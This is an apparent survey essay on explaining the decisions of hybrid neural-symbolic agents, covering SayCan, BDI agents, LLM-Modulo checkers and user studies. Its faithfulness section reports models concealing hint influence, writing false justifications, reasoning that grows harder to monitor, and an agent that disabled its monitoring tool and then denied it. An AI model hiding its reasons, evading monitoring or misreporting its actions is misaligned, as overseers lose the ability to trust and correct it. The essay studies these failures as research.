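The "history" is what the robot has observed and done so far. On a benchmark of long tasks, the controller completed 57.9% after the first step, compared with 25.0% and 40.9% for two kinds of controller without this structure. A user can see which step the robot is on and what comes next. But the part that selects the current step also learned from demonstrations, so the robot cannot necessarily explain why it moved on to the next step.

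### "Because I observed it"

*Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (Mota and Sridharan, 2020) combines deep learning with non-monotonic logic, in which new information can overturn earlier conclusions. A robot using this logic can assume that it can stack a block on any object, then withdraw the assumption when it learns that the object has an irregular surface. The paper's robot, a Baxter, arranges objects on a table. It first tries to use logic to determine whether a stack is stable or an object is hidden. If it can't, a neural network examines the relevant part of the image. The program also fits decision trees to the images that train the network and turns reliable branches into new logical rules.

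The robot can describe its plan, justify an action, explain why it didn't take another one, and explain a belief. For example, it picked up a green can because it had to pick up the white block underneath, and it didn't put the block on a mug because the mug had an irregular surface. To explain a belief, the program works backwards. It finds a rule that would produce the belief, checks that the rule's conditions held, and repeats this for each condition until no rule applies.

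Mota and Sridharan asked 400 questions about 100 plans for real scenes, with and without some of the learned rules. Precision is the share of an answer's statements that belonged there, and recall is the share of expected statements that the answer included.

| Question | Precision without the rules | Precision with them | Recall without the rules | Recall with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was the plan? | 74.9% | 100% | 63.3% | 100% |
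| Why this action? | 72.2% | 94.0% | 65.0% | 94.0% |
| Why not that action? | 100% | 95.9% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Why this belief? | 95.7% | 100% | 95.7% | 100% |

The rules also cut the share of incorrect plans from 55% to zero and raised the share of optimal plans from 33% to 89%. Since the robot plans with these rules, it can cite them as real reasons for its plans, though not for the network's judgements.

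The backwards search ends when it reaches an observation from the camera. When asked why it believed that the white block was below the green can, the robot answers that it observed this at step zero. Its recognition of spatial relations was wrong about 15% of the time, and the program treats any observation with a high enough probability as certain. If an explanation relies on three such observations and their errors are independent, all three are correct only 0.85³, or about 61%, of the time. The near-perfect scores in the table presumably show that the logic handled the robot's beliefs correctly, not that the beliefs were always true.

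More recent work adds predictions to the observations. *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Dodampegama and Sridharan, 2025) describes an agent that reasons logically about how to help teammates it has never worked with. Learned models predict what the teammates will do, and a foundation model (a large, general-purpose network) suggests which goals may come next. Such an agent could explain that it fetched a plate because it expected someone to set the table. Its logical reasoning could not explain that expectation, which came from a learned model.

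### A symbolic model of a deep agent

The designs so far use symbols in the agent's decisions. In *Explaining Decisions of a Deep Reinforcement Learner with a Cognitive Architecture*, Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues instead leave a deep agent in control and build a symbolic model of it in ACT-R, a program that imitates human memory and reasoning. The agent plays a small game in StarCraft II, where reaching a green beacon earns a low reward and reaching an orange one earns a high reward. It always clicks on the orange beacon if there is one. This fails when the green beacon is directly in its path, because the agent runs into it and the round ends.

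The ACT-R model stores examples of past scenes. Each example contains a symbolic description, the action an expert would take, and the 256 activations of one layer of the agent's network. In a new scene, the model finds the example with the most similar activations and predicts that the agent will take that example's action. Over 100 runs, it predicted 70.09% of the agent's actions correctly. Its accuracy was close to 100% when only the green beacon was present, 49.04% with both beacons and a clear path, and 36.04% when the green beacon was in the way.

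The model scores low because it mistakes blocked paths for clear ones and clear paths for blocked ones, which suggests that the network's activations don't distinguish them. A separate analysis grouped similar activations and also found the two kinds of scenes completely mixed together. Somers and colleagues conclude that the agent lacks the concept of "blocking", rather than just failing to find a way around. An expert would find this a useful answer to "Why didn't you go around?", and a log of the agent's actions could not have supplied it.

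However, a different part of the network chooses where the agent clicks, and it could contain information about blocking that the studied layer lacks. The studied layer does feed the value estimate, which should be lower when the path is blocked, so the missing distinction is still good evidence of a gap in what the network learned. Like a probe, the method can test only the concepts that someone suggests.

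### When the choice is the hard part

Confining a network to perception or movement sometimes doesn't reduce performance. In *SYMBOLIZER* (2026), a network that processes images and text translates a scene into symbols, and an ordinary search finds the plan. On tasks such as stacking blocks and Towers of Hanoi, this worked far better than letting the network plan directly. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) also has a network describe the starting situation, then uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) to plan under explicit rules, so the network doesn't have to keep working out which actions are possible. In these tasks, people can write down what each action does and what counts as success.

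In chess, by contrast, the program already knows where every piece is, so a network used only for perception would be useless. The hard part is judging which of several legal moves is better, and AlphaZero uses its network for that. A BDI agent that chose between hand-written chess plans could explain itself well, but it would probably lose to AlphaZero.

Written goals can also become outdated. Lyu and colleagues tested this with a simulated taxi that could collect a coupon worth 10 points and deliver a passenger. The delivery was worth 50 points at first and 5 fewer in each new task, and every movement subtracted a point. From the eighth task on, the best plan was to collect the coupon and ignore the passenger. An earlier system with the fixed goal of delivering the passenger kept doing so. SDRL, whose only goal is to find a plan that scores higher than the last one, switched to the coupon.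 SDRL made the better choice, although the earlier system could have explained its choice more clearly by saying, "I am delivering the passenger because that is my goal."

As a compromise, developers could have the network predict quantities that people understand and write a rule to compare them. Suppose the coffee agent gives kitchen coffee 3 points for quality and shop coffee 9, and subtracts a point per minute. If the network predicts 4 minutes for the kitchen and 15 for the shop, the totals are −1 and −6. The agent can explain that it preferred the kitchen because it expected the shop to take 15 minutes, and a user who knows about the public holiday can correct it. This approach has the same limit as splitting a value estimate into parts, which is the same idea. Someone has to name the quantities that matter, and that is harder for Go than for coffee.

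## What changes when the guiding network is a language model?

A large language model makes it easier to name what matters in a decision, because it already has words for most things people talk about. Given the words so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and multiplying these probabilities word by word gives the probability of a whole phrase. Developers can generate new text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, or they can compare the probabilities the model assigns to several finished phrases.

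A language model can propose actions or estimate their value, and either ability can replace part of what AlphaZero's network does. In Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method, the model writes several possible next steps towards a solution and rates how promising each one is. The steps serve as action proposals and the ratings as value estimates, and an ordinary search procedure decides which steps to follow up. In other agents, the model writes a complete plan and a separate program tests it. A robot with a fixed set of skills can use the model to rank them.

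Each node in such a search tree is a piece of text, so people can read it, unlike MuZero's hidden states. But its rating is as unexplained as any other value estimate.

### SayCan's two numbers

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, describe SayCan, an early system in which a language model guided a robot in an office kitchen. The robot had a set of short skills, such as "find a sponge", which neural networks carried out. It chose each step as follows:

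1. The language model, PaLM, gives each skill's description a probability of being the right next step for the user's instruction.
2. A value network estimates from the current camera image how likely the robot is to complete each skill. Training gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the value estimate is a probability of success.
3. The program multiplies the two numbers for each skill, and the robot carries out the skill with the highest product.
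4. The program adds that skill to the text PaLM reads and starts again, until the highest-scoring option is "done".

Multiplying makes sense if a skill that fails contributes nothing to the task. Suppose a user has spilled a coke and asks for something to clean it up. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

| Skill | Language model's score | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a sponge | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.300 |
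| Find a coke can | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.015 |

These numbers give exact contrastive explanations. The language model scores the sponge 1.67 times as high as the can, but the estimated chance of success is 1.5 times as high for the can. The robot looks for a sponge because the language model rates it as more relevant, even though the robot would be more likely to find the can. The main reason it doesn't try to pick up the sponge yet is that it would probably fail.

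The replacement test is also easy here, since anyone can change a number and multiply again. When Ahn and colleagues removed the success estimates, the share of correct plans across 101 instructions fell from 84% to 67%. For the 11 instructions that depended most on the current state of the robot and the kitchen, it fell from 64% to 18%. The researchers also traced 65% of the mistakes to the language model and 35% to the success estimates.

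The sequence of steps is readable, but nothing explains the 0.50, so Ahn and colleagues go too far in calling the result a "fully explainable sequence of steps". PaLM may have scored the sponge highly because sponges clean up spills, or because of some phrase in the examples in its prompt. The wording of a skill's description can matter too. Each extra word multiplies the probability by at most 1, so a longer description of the same skill tends to score lower unless the developers correct for length. The 0.60 comes from a network that reads camera images, so it could depend on something irrelevant, such as the blue carpet.

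SayCan also chooses one step at a time, so it has no principal variation to show the user. If someone asks why the robot didn't fetch a mop, the answer may be that its list of skills didn't include fetching a mop, so neither network scored that option.

### A guide that writes down its reasons

SayCan had trouble with requests such as "bring me a snack that isn't an apple". Ahn and colleagues found that it helped to have PaLM write a short explanation before scoring the skills. When a user asked for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, PaLM restated the two requirements and wrote that it would bring the lime soda. The program then added this text to the prompt that PaLM used to score the skills. The researchers show only a few successful examples, so it is unclear how often this works.

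AlphaZero's network can assign a move a prior of 0.9, but it gives no reason. A language model can add a reason in ordinary words, without designers choosing the concepts beforehand. In this version of SayCan, the reason can also affect which skill is chosen, because it is part of PaLM's input when PaLM scores the skills.

A language model writes from beginning to end, so a reason it writes after choosing an action cannot have caused that action. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) describes a prompt that asks a language model for an overview of its approach and then a list of actions. Each entry contains, in order, the action's name, the objects involved, a reason for the action and a statement confirming that the reasoning is correct. If the model follows this order, the reason may affect only later actions, but the overview could have affected any action in the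 list because it comes first.

The text a language model writes before making a choice can leave out most of what led to that choice. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale* describes a thought experiment from researchers at Bar-Ilan University. A person solving a problem at a blackboard loses their memory every ten seconds and can write only one word before each lapse. The words help the person reach the solution, but they don't record the thinking done in each ten seconds. Similarly, a language model rereads the earlier words of its written reasoning, usually called its chain of thought, but the text doesn't include the calculations that produce each word.

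### Does the reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Researchers can test a model's written reasoning by adding something to a question that changes the model's answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In a 2023 experiment, Turpin and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. The pattern influenced the models' later answers, but their reasoning didn't mention it. In an invented example from TecnoAndroid, a model asked for Australia's capital might choose Sydney when it is option A and give the city's fame as the reason.

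Those models were not trained to reason at length, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 were. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested both in 2025 by putting six types of hints into exam questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude's reasoning acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length is not a sign of honesty. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), they often wrote false justifications instead.

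Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced and checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

Across 10,276 such cases, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the variation. These figures come from another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge. A second procedure first searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models:

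| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged (Claude as judge) | Acknowledged (keywords first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| It appears in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

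The professor hint has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. The keyword search accepted any mention of the professor, whereas Claude judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Reasoning that mentions the professor and then gives an unrelated argument for the same answer would pass the keyword search but fail Claude's check. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little unless the criterion used to measure it is also reported.

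This also makes the studies hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier 39%, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judge's criterion was broader, and the model may have changed. Some switches may also have happened by chance. There were 186 switches with a sixth hint, which only moved the wrong answer to position A. If chance caused about as many switches for the other hints, it could account for over a quarter of the 650 cases in the first row. In those cases, the hint would not have influenced the answer, so there would have been no influence for the reasoning to mention.

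Users who see only an agent's final answer may miss a reason that appears in its reasoning text. In a rougher count based on keywords alone, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93% and 0%.

Exame reports an objection that Zaman and Srivastava raised to all such tests. They showed that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. A model might work backwards from the hinted answer to find steps that lead to it, and those steps might then help produce the answer. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. Reasoning can therefore be incomplete and still be relevant. But if a user asks why the model gave this answer instead of the one it would have given without the hint, a contrastive explanation has to include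 the hint.

### Testing reasoning without planted hints

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions, which don't usually contain planted hints. For example, a model might answer yes to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", with a plausible argument each time. The rate of unfaithful reasoning was as high as 13% for one model, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. These rates don't conflict with the results of the hint tests, because those tests consider only cases where something is known to have swayed the answer. This test would also miss a consistent bias that never produces a contradiction.

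*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests whether changing a prompt changes the model's behaviour. Besides false reasons, it found reasoning that contained no false statements but left out an important part of the decision. It gives examples of such omissions but does not report how often they occur.

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), models had to represent sources faithfully even when this conflicted with their safety training. GPT-4o's main failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it in its reasoning, which discussed the document's structure. In 65.1% of its responses, Claude Sonnet argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. This reasoning is more informative than GPT-4o's omission, but a reader who hadn't seen the original instruction would not know that the model had replaced its task with another.

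Researchers can also apply the replacement test to the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four versions, developed by Lanham and colleagues: asking for the answer without the reasoning, inserting a mistake, rephrasing the text, and replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same despite a serious mistake or the filler, it probably didn't depend on the reasoning. Rephrasing the text shouldn't change the answer.

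*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research suggesting that a model's written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the task. In other cases, a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. This suggests that written steps deserve more trust in a long calculation than in an easy choice. PaLM could probably rank a sponge first for a spill without writing anything, so its explanation might not affect the ranking. A developer could test whether an explanation affects a choice by replacing "lime soda" in the text with "water" and seeing whether the robot fetches water. If it does, the text influences the choice, but the test would not show why PaLM wrote "lime soda".

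Training can make written reasons more or less faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an experiment in which rewarding models only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without lowering accuracy. *CRoS* (2026) presents a training method that rewards a causal link between the reasoning and the answer. In one of its examples, seven models trained in different ways all switched from the correct answer, 1, to the hinted answer, 0. Most justified 0 without mentioning the hint, but the CRoS model and one other mentioned it, so a reader could see the reason for their wrong answers.

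Newer models may also write down less of their reasoning. Инк, a Russian business magazine, reports that OpenAI researchers compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that newer ones increasingly solve hard tasks without detailed intermediate steps. Gonzales (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI also acknowledges that this model is harder to monitor through its written reasoning. Explanation methods that rely on this text could therefore become less useful as models improve.

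### Checking the proposal instead of explaining the proposer

An agent often doesn't have to rely on the language model's reasons, because another program can check the model's proposal. Suppose the mail robot has 35% battery, each corridor uses 15%, and a rule requires at least 10% at all times. The language model proposes driving through two corridors to room 12. The checker simulates the plan, finds that the battery would be at 5% after the second corridor, and rejects it. Given this result, the model proposes charging first, and the new plan passes. Designs in which an independent checker guarantees correctness are called LLM-Modulo.

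The robot can now justify its plan by showing that every step meets its conditions and that the last one achieves the goal. This holds however the language model came up with the plan. Even if it suggested the north corridor because of a blue carpet, the route will work as long as the checker's map and rules are right. A person deciding whether to use the robot in another building would also have less need for a causal account, because the checker would reject any bad routes the language model proposed there. Proof checkers in mathematics similarly accept a proof only if every step follows from the rules, regardless of who or what wrote it.

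The checker has to be independent of the language model. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which language models made their plans worse by criticising them, while reliable external checkers improved the plans. The paper's own study measured how well language models plan without a checker. The researchers wrote 50 tasks in plain English, each with a hidden formal model that specifies what every action requires and does. In one domain, for example, a server can take on more traffic only if its load is below its capacity. Ten of the tasks had no solution.

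When the models wrote a complete plan in advance, the best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks. Tree of Thoughts used about ten times as much text as asking for a plan directly, and methods that used less text did at least as well. When the agents acted step by step and an impossible action ended the attempt, the best result was 40%. Acting step by step can't be harder in principle, because an agent could write its whole plan first and then carry it out. But the agents changed things much more often than they checked the current situation, and most failures came from trying actions whose conditions weren't met. At least one of the four models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, is small and old, and current models would probably do better.

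The hidden model also explains failures by identifying the first impossible action and the condition that was not met, such as the server having room. This is a fact about the plan that doesn't depend on the language model's account, but it doesn't explain why the language model chose a full server.

The fact that a plan passed a checker doesn't explain why the agent found it before other valid plans. Suppose that on each attempt a model proposes a short valid plan with probability 0.02 and a longer valid plan with probability 0.30, and that everything else it proposes fails. If the attempts are independent and the agent accepts the first valid plan, it ends up with the short one only 0.02/0.32, or about 6%, of the time. Both plans would pass the checker, so the choice between them depends on the model's proposal probabilities, which work like AlphaZero's prior.

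When a language model proposes plans and a checker only accepts or rejects them, the answer to "Why not the shorter plan?" is that the model never proposed it. If the user supplied the shorter plan, the checker could confirm that it works, but this would be a new test made after the decision. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues score a plan's length by dividing the shortest possible length by the plan's length, so a 12-step plan for a task that can be done in 6 steps scores 0.5. Computing this score requires knowing the length of the shortest plan, which such a checker doesn't provide.

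Even if a checker rejects a thousand plans, a valid plan may still exist. Showing that a task is unsolvable requires a separate proof, which planning researchers know how to produce and certify for formal tasks. The language models recognised unsolvable tasks in under 10% of attempts.

Checking a plan also works only when someone can write down the conditions it must meet. If the robot's map doesn't include crowds, a route through a crowd will pass the check. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), current verifiers can handle plans of 5 to 30 actions in limited environments, but not open-ended work of 50 to 500 or more actions, such as software engineering. For that kind of work, there may be little to explain the agent's choices besides the reasons the language model gives.

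### Language models inside goal-and-plan agents

A BDI agent records its beliefs, goals and plans, so it can explain itself without asking the language model for reasons. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends letting a language model suggest beliefs and draft plans, while explicit rules decide whether to adopt, continue or revise them. In the coffee example, a language model might suggest borrowing a card from a colleague. The agent would adopt this plan only after checking that the colleague was in and that borrowing was allowed. It could then truthfully explain why it accepted the plan from its symbolic record alone. The record would also show that the plan came from the language model, but not why the model suggested it.

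This arrangement needs beliefs and plans in a form that rules can check, and a standard vocabulary may help. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) defines a vocabulary for beliefs, desires and intentions. Other programs can use it to query an agent's recorded mental states, including in systems that use language models.

*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, which keeps the BDI cycle but stores beliefs and plan conditions as ordinary sentences. Another network determines whether the beliefs imply a plan's condition. Suppose the agent believes "Ann's lights are off and her coat is gone", and a plan requires that Ann is out. The network may classify the belief as implying the condition, and the agent will then use the plan. Every sentence in an explanation of this choice is readable, but the link between the belief and the condition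 is a network's output. A conventional BDI agent makes that link with a fixed rule, which people can check.

A language model can also have no part in the decision. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), it translates a user's question for a planning system and puts the system's computed explanation into words, much like the language models that narrate search trees. The reasons come from the planner, though the language model can distort them.

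Many agents will draw on both recorded beliefs and text written by a language model, and an explanation should distinguish the two. "I had a card" can come from the agent's recorded beliefs, while "kitchen coffee seemed more convenient" may be a sentence the language model wrote. Even an agent's account of its own actions can be false. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure that an agent had removed a monitoring tool and then falsely denied it. An independent log of actions is enough to expose a false statement about what an agent did, but exposing a false statement about why it did so requires changing the supposed reason and running the agent again.

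## Do these explanations help people understand the agent and catch its errors?

Developers can check an explanation by changing the supposed reason and running the agent again, but most users have only the explanation. Researchers have measured at least five possible effects on users: satisfaction, increased trust, better predictions of what the agent will do, success at finding its faults, and better decisions when using its advice. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. In the SameGame study, for example, people found a deceptive explanation useful.

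### Five developers and 13 lost games

The closest test of a hybrid agent is in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021). Its agent plays Tug of War, the two-lane strategy game, and unlike the earlier agents for that game, it searches ahead, using three learned functions. An action ranker picks 20 promising purchases for the agent and 10 for its opponent. A transition model predicts the state of the game 30 seconds later for each of the 200 combinations. The program repeats both steps from each predicted state, with 5 purchases for the agent and 3 for its opponent, which gives up to 3,000 predicted states a minute ahead. A value function estimates the chance of winning from each of these, and minimax carries the estimates back to the current state.

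The tree is readable because each state lists the health of the bases, the agent's money, both players' buildings, and the number of soldiers of each type in each quarter of a lane. The value function also splits the chance of winning by how the game is won, such as 88.8% for destroying the enemy's top base. The interface first shows the principal variation, and the user can expand other purchases next to it.

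Three of the system's main programmers and two of the agent's designers spent about four hours looking for mistakes in 13 games that the agent had lost. Early decisions told them little, because almost every purchase had the same estimated chance of winning. They had more success just before the estimate dropped sharply, and at decisions where the estimates differed visibly between purchases. They found errors such as these:

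- A badly damaged base regained health, which the rules don't allow.
- The opponent had two Immortal soldiers but no building that could produce them.
- In two predicted futures, both players built only in the top lane, yet the number of soldiers in the bottom lane differed.
- One of the agent's bases had almost no health left, so the game should have ended. The program predicted another round anyway and gave the agent a chance of winning it, which raised the rank of a losing line.
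- Two nearly identical lines led to nearly identical states, but the value function predicted a win in the top lane for one and in the bottom lane for the other.

MuZero's Gomoku search tree also continued after the game was over, but researchers needed a decoder to see this. Here, anyone who knew the rules could notice the problem.

The team then wrote a script to look for rising base health in every tree from six of the lost games. In four of those games, the error appeared just before the loss, and the predicted rise was sometimes more than 10%. The developers suspected that the transition model had seen too few badly damaged bases, because the agent usually won late in training. The script may be the study's most useful result, because once a person has found one example and described it in general terms, a program can count the rest without anyone reading more trees.

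The evidence is limited because the users had built the agent themselves and no comparison group examined the same games without the trees. Lam and colleagues also didn't correct the errors and replay the decisions, so nobody knows which errors made the agent lose a game. Most of the errors broke a rule that people already knew, so the study doesn't show whether people would catch errors like KataGo's inflated estimates for its rings of stones, which broke no rule of Go. Comparing similar positions exposed the contradictory predictions about the two lanes, but it wouldn't expose a network that overrates all similar positions by the same amount.

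### The same kind of tree in other hands

In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) gave explanations of a Tug of War agent to people with no training in AI. They organised the sessions as an after-action review, a debriefing method the US Army developed in the 1970s. At each chosen decision, participants said what they thought should happen, watched the game, described what had happened and why, and suggested changes.

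*From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes a study in which 11 people could follow an agent's search tree into the future, while another 11 saw only the same agent's possible purchases and their values. The group with the full tree made 48 statements that used the explanation to comment on the agent's reasoning, and the other group made 20. Ten of the 11 people with the tree made at least one such statement, compared with 5 of the 11 without it.

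The tree also changed the kind of fault that people reported. Without it, they made four reports, all questioning the agent's strategy, such as its failure to spend all its money. With it, they made nine, and some compared a prediction, such as the number of soldiers, with what happened next. These counts don't measure whether the reports were correct, and they include complaints that the explanation was confusing.

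Participants also ran into the limit that the earlier examples suggest. One followed the tree down to its values and asked, "Where does the % come from?", but the interface didn't explain this. Of the 21 people whose screen recordings the researchers could analyse, 10 only moved around the diagram or zoomed in and never opened further branches, so they saw only what the designers had chosen to show first.

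Alan Fern, one of the researchers, is quoted by Oregon State University as saying that success varied widely when reviewers could explore however they liked, which suggested that they needed a structured process. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI’s Faults with AAR/AI*, tested this with 65 people who had played strategy games but never taken an AI course. Everyone saw the same trees, cut down to 5 of the 20 purchases, for two decisions that contained ten known errors. A coin flip determined who would use the review process. The averages per person were:

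| | With the review (33 people) | Without it (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten errors found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that matched a known error | 17.9% | 11.6% |

Going by the averages in the table, people found about three times as many errors with the review as without it. Khanna and colleagues write that the review made people almost six times as likely to find any particular error, but that figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities.

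Even with the review, participants missed more than three quarters of the errors, although the researchers had exaggerated some of them because people in a pilot study could rarely spot them. Sessions were limited to two hours, so more time might have helped. The low share of reports that matched the list is harder to interpret, because the researchers had told participants to report anything they considered a problem, and a reasonable objection to the agent's strategy would not match.

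The review group also spent longer on each decision, answered more questions, had to finish one row of the tree before starting another, and could label the problems they found. The study can't separate the effects of these differences. Those in the group who used labels about counting, the game or the AI's predictions tended to find more errors. One person, for example, noticed that nine soldiers should have been on the field but the tree showed only six.

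Half of the ten errors were in the transition model and half in the value function, and the review helped with both. But a user could spot at least one of the value errors without knowing the true chance of winning, because the tree put that chance at over 99% after one purchase and 0.1% after a very similar one. It would be much harder to notice that a believable 84% should have been 50%. The study also had no group without explanations, so it supports the review process rather than the tree itself.

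### Describing an agent and predicting it

Someone can understand an agent in general and still be unable to predict its next action. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) measured both abilities in 124 people who had not studied AI. The agent controlled a tank that had to attack one of four objects at a time. It chose by reward decomposition, with six kinds of reward, and did not search.

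Participants predicted each of 14 decisions before seeing what the agent did. Depending on their group, they then saw saliency maps, bars for the six kinds of reward, both or neither. At the end, they described how the agent worked. The researchers scored these descriptions mainly on four points, such as whether participants noticed that the agent preferred large, healthy targets.

Only the group that saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), an earlier report of the experiment, also compares everyone who saw a given type of explanation with everyone who didn't. In that comparison, the reward bars made a significant difference, while the saliency maps made a smaller one that could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.086).

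In some situations, however, the people who had seen both explanations predicted the agent's next action worse than every other group. They also reported a disproportionately high mental workload. In all four groups, prediction success varied widely from one decision to the next, and there was no evidence that any group improved during the session. Someone who has learned that the agent attacks large, healthy enemies can describe it well, but may not be able to predict which of two similar ones it will attack.

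Saliency maps have mixed results elsewhere too. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted what a Pac-Man agent would do equally well from saliency maps and from plain screenshots. The grandmasters who got better at finding AlphaZero's moves had studied whole lines of play rather than saliency maps.

Maps may be more useful for showing that an agent relies on something obviously irrelevant. Anderson and colleagues describe an experiment by Greydanus and co-workers, who added hint pixels to the images of a game. Saliency maps helped people without AI training identify the agents that had learned to rely on the hints. An accurate map might reveal the mail robot's dependence on the blue carpet in the same way. A map helps less when the agent relies on something that seems sensible, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong.

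### Watching the agent instead

Behaviour summaries show people short clips of what an agent does, usually in situations where the choice of action matters a lot, but leave out its reasoning. Huber, Weitz and colleagues combined such summaries with saliency maps in 2021. People's understanding of the agents clearly improved when the clips showed important situations, but in most cases adding the maps did not significantly improve it further.

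In these summaries, an algorithm picks the clips. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) instead lets users describe what they want to see, such as a car that starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The program translates the description into a logical formula and searches a library of recordings for matching clips.

The researchers tested this by asking people with some knowledge of AI to find faults in driving agents. An earlier version of the paper, *ASQ-IT* (2023), reports thirteen participants. One faulty agent combined ordinary driving with behaviour from an agent that tried to hit other cars. People who could request clips did better than people who saw a fixed summary. They were also more engaged, and they formed their own hypotheses, then confirmed or rejected them.

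Searching recorded clips of an agent's behavior works for any agent, however unreadable its network, because it needs only the recordings. Suppose the mail robot's supervisor asks for clips in which the north corridor is crowded. If they show the robot driving into the crowd whenever the carpet is blue, the supervisor has found the fault without a search tree or a probe. But the search can reveal this fault only if the library of recordings contains such a clip. In the original building, the blue corridors were always empty, so the search would find nothing.

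### What people prefer and what they trust

Trust is easier to measure than understanding because researchers can ask people about it. Winikoff tested the explanations from goal-plan trees in an online experiment and analysed 104 responses. Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive explanations, and a third received none.

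Contrastive explanations led to significantly more trust than full ones for both machines. On a five-point scale, median trust with contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone, while with full ones it was between 3.0 and 3.2 for both. With no explanation, it was 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone, and neither type of explanation changed trust significantly compared with giving none. So the experiment supports choosing short explanations over long ones, but gives little reason to expect that explaining will raise trust at all.

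Everyone later compared the two explanations for each scenario and said which they preferred. These preferences didn't match the effects on people's belief that the agent had done the right thing:

| Scenarios | Preferred explanation | Belief that the agent acted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Contrastive | Higher with contrastive than with full explanations |
| 3 and 4 | Full | Lower with full explanations than with none |
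| 5 and 6 | No significant preference | No significant difference |

In scenarios 3 and 4, people preferred the type of explanation that had made others doubt the agent. Winikoff suspects that explanations can lower confidence when they are too long or complex. The preference in scenario 3 may have come from a badly chosen foil. The contrastive explanation said why the robot had flipped the pancake with a spatula instead of throwing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to be flipped. Someone who had never considered throwing it would miss that information.

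These agents had no guiding network. More trust counted as a good result in the experiment because the agents were presumed trustworthy. The experiment can't show whether people would trust an agent less after reading an explanation that contained a mistake.

### Why more trust can be a bad result

An explanation can be fluent and complete even when the network's estimate behind it is wrong, as KataGo's estimates were in the ring attacks. A user who trusts the agent more because of such an explanation is worse off than one who ignores it.

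A simple calculation shows why average trust is a poor measure. Suppose a person has to accept or reject the mail robot's choice between two corridors, exactly one of which is right. Without an explanation, the person accepts 80% of the choices, good and bad alike. A persuasive explanation makes the person accept all of them. An informative one makes the person accept 95% of the good choices but only half of the bad ones. Out of 100 decisions, the person and the robot together get this many right:

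| Explanation | Robot right 80 times | Robot right 40 times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 44 |
| Persuasive | 80 | 40 |
| Informative | 86 | 68 |

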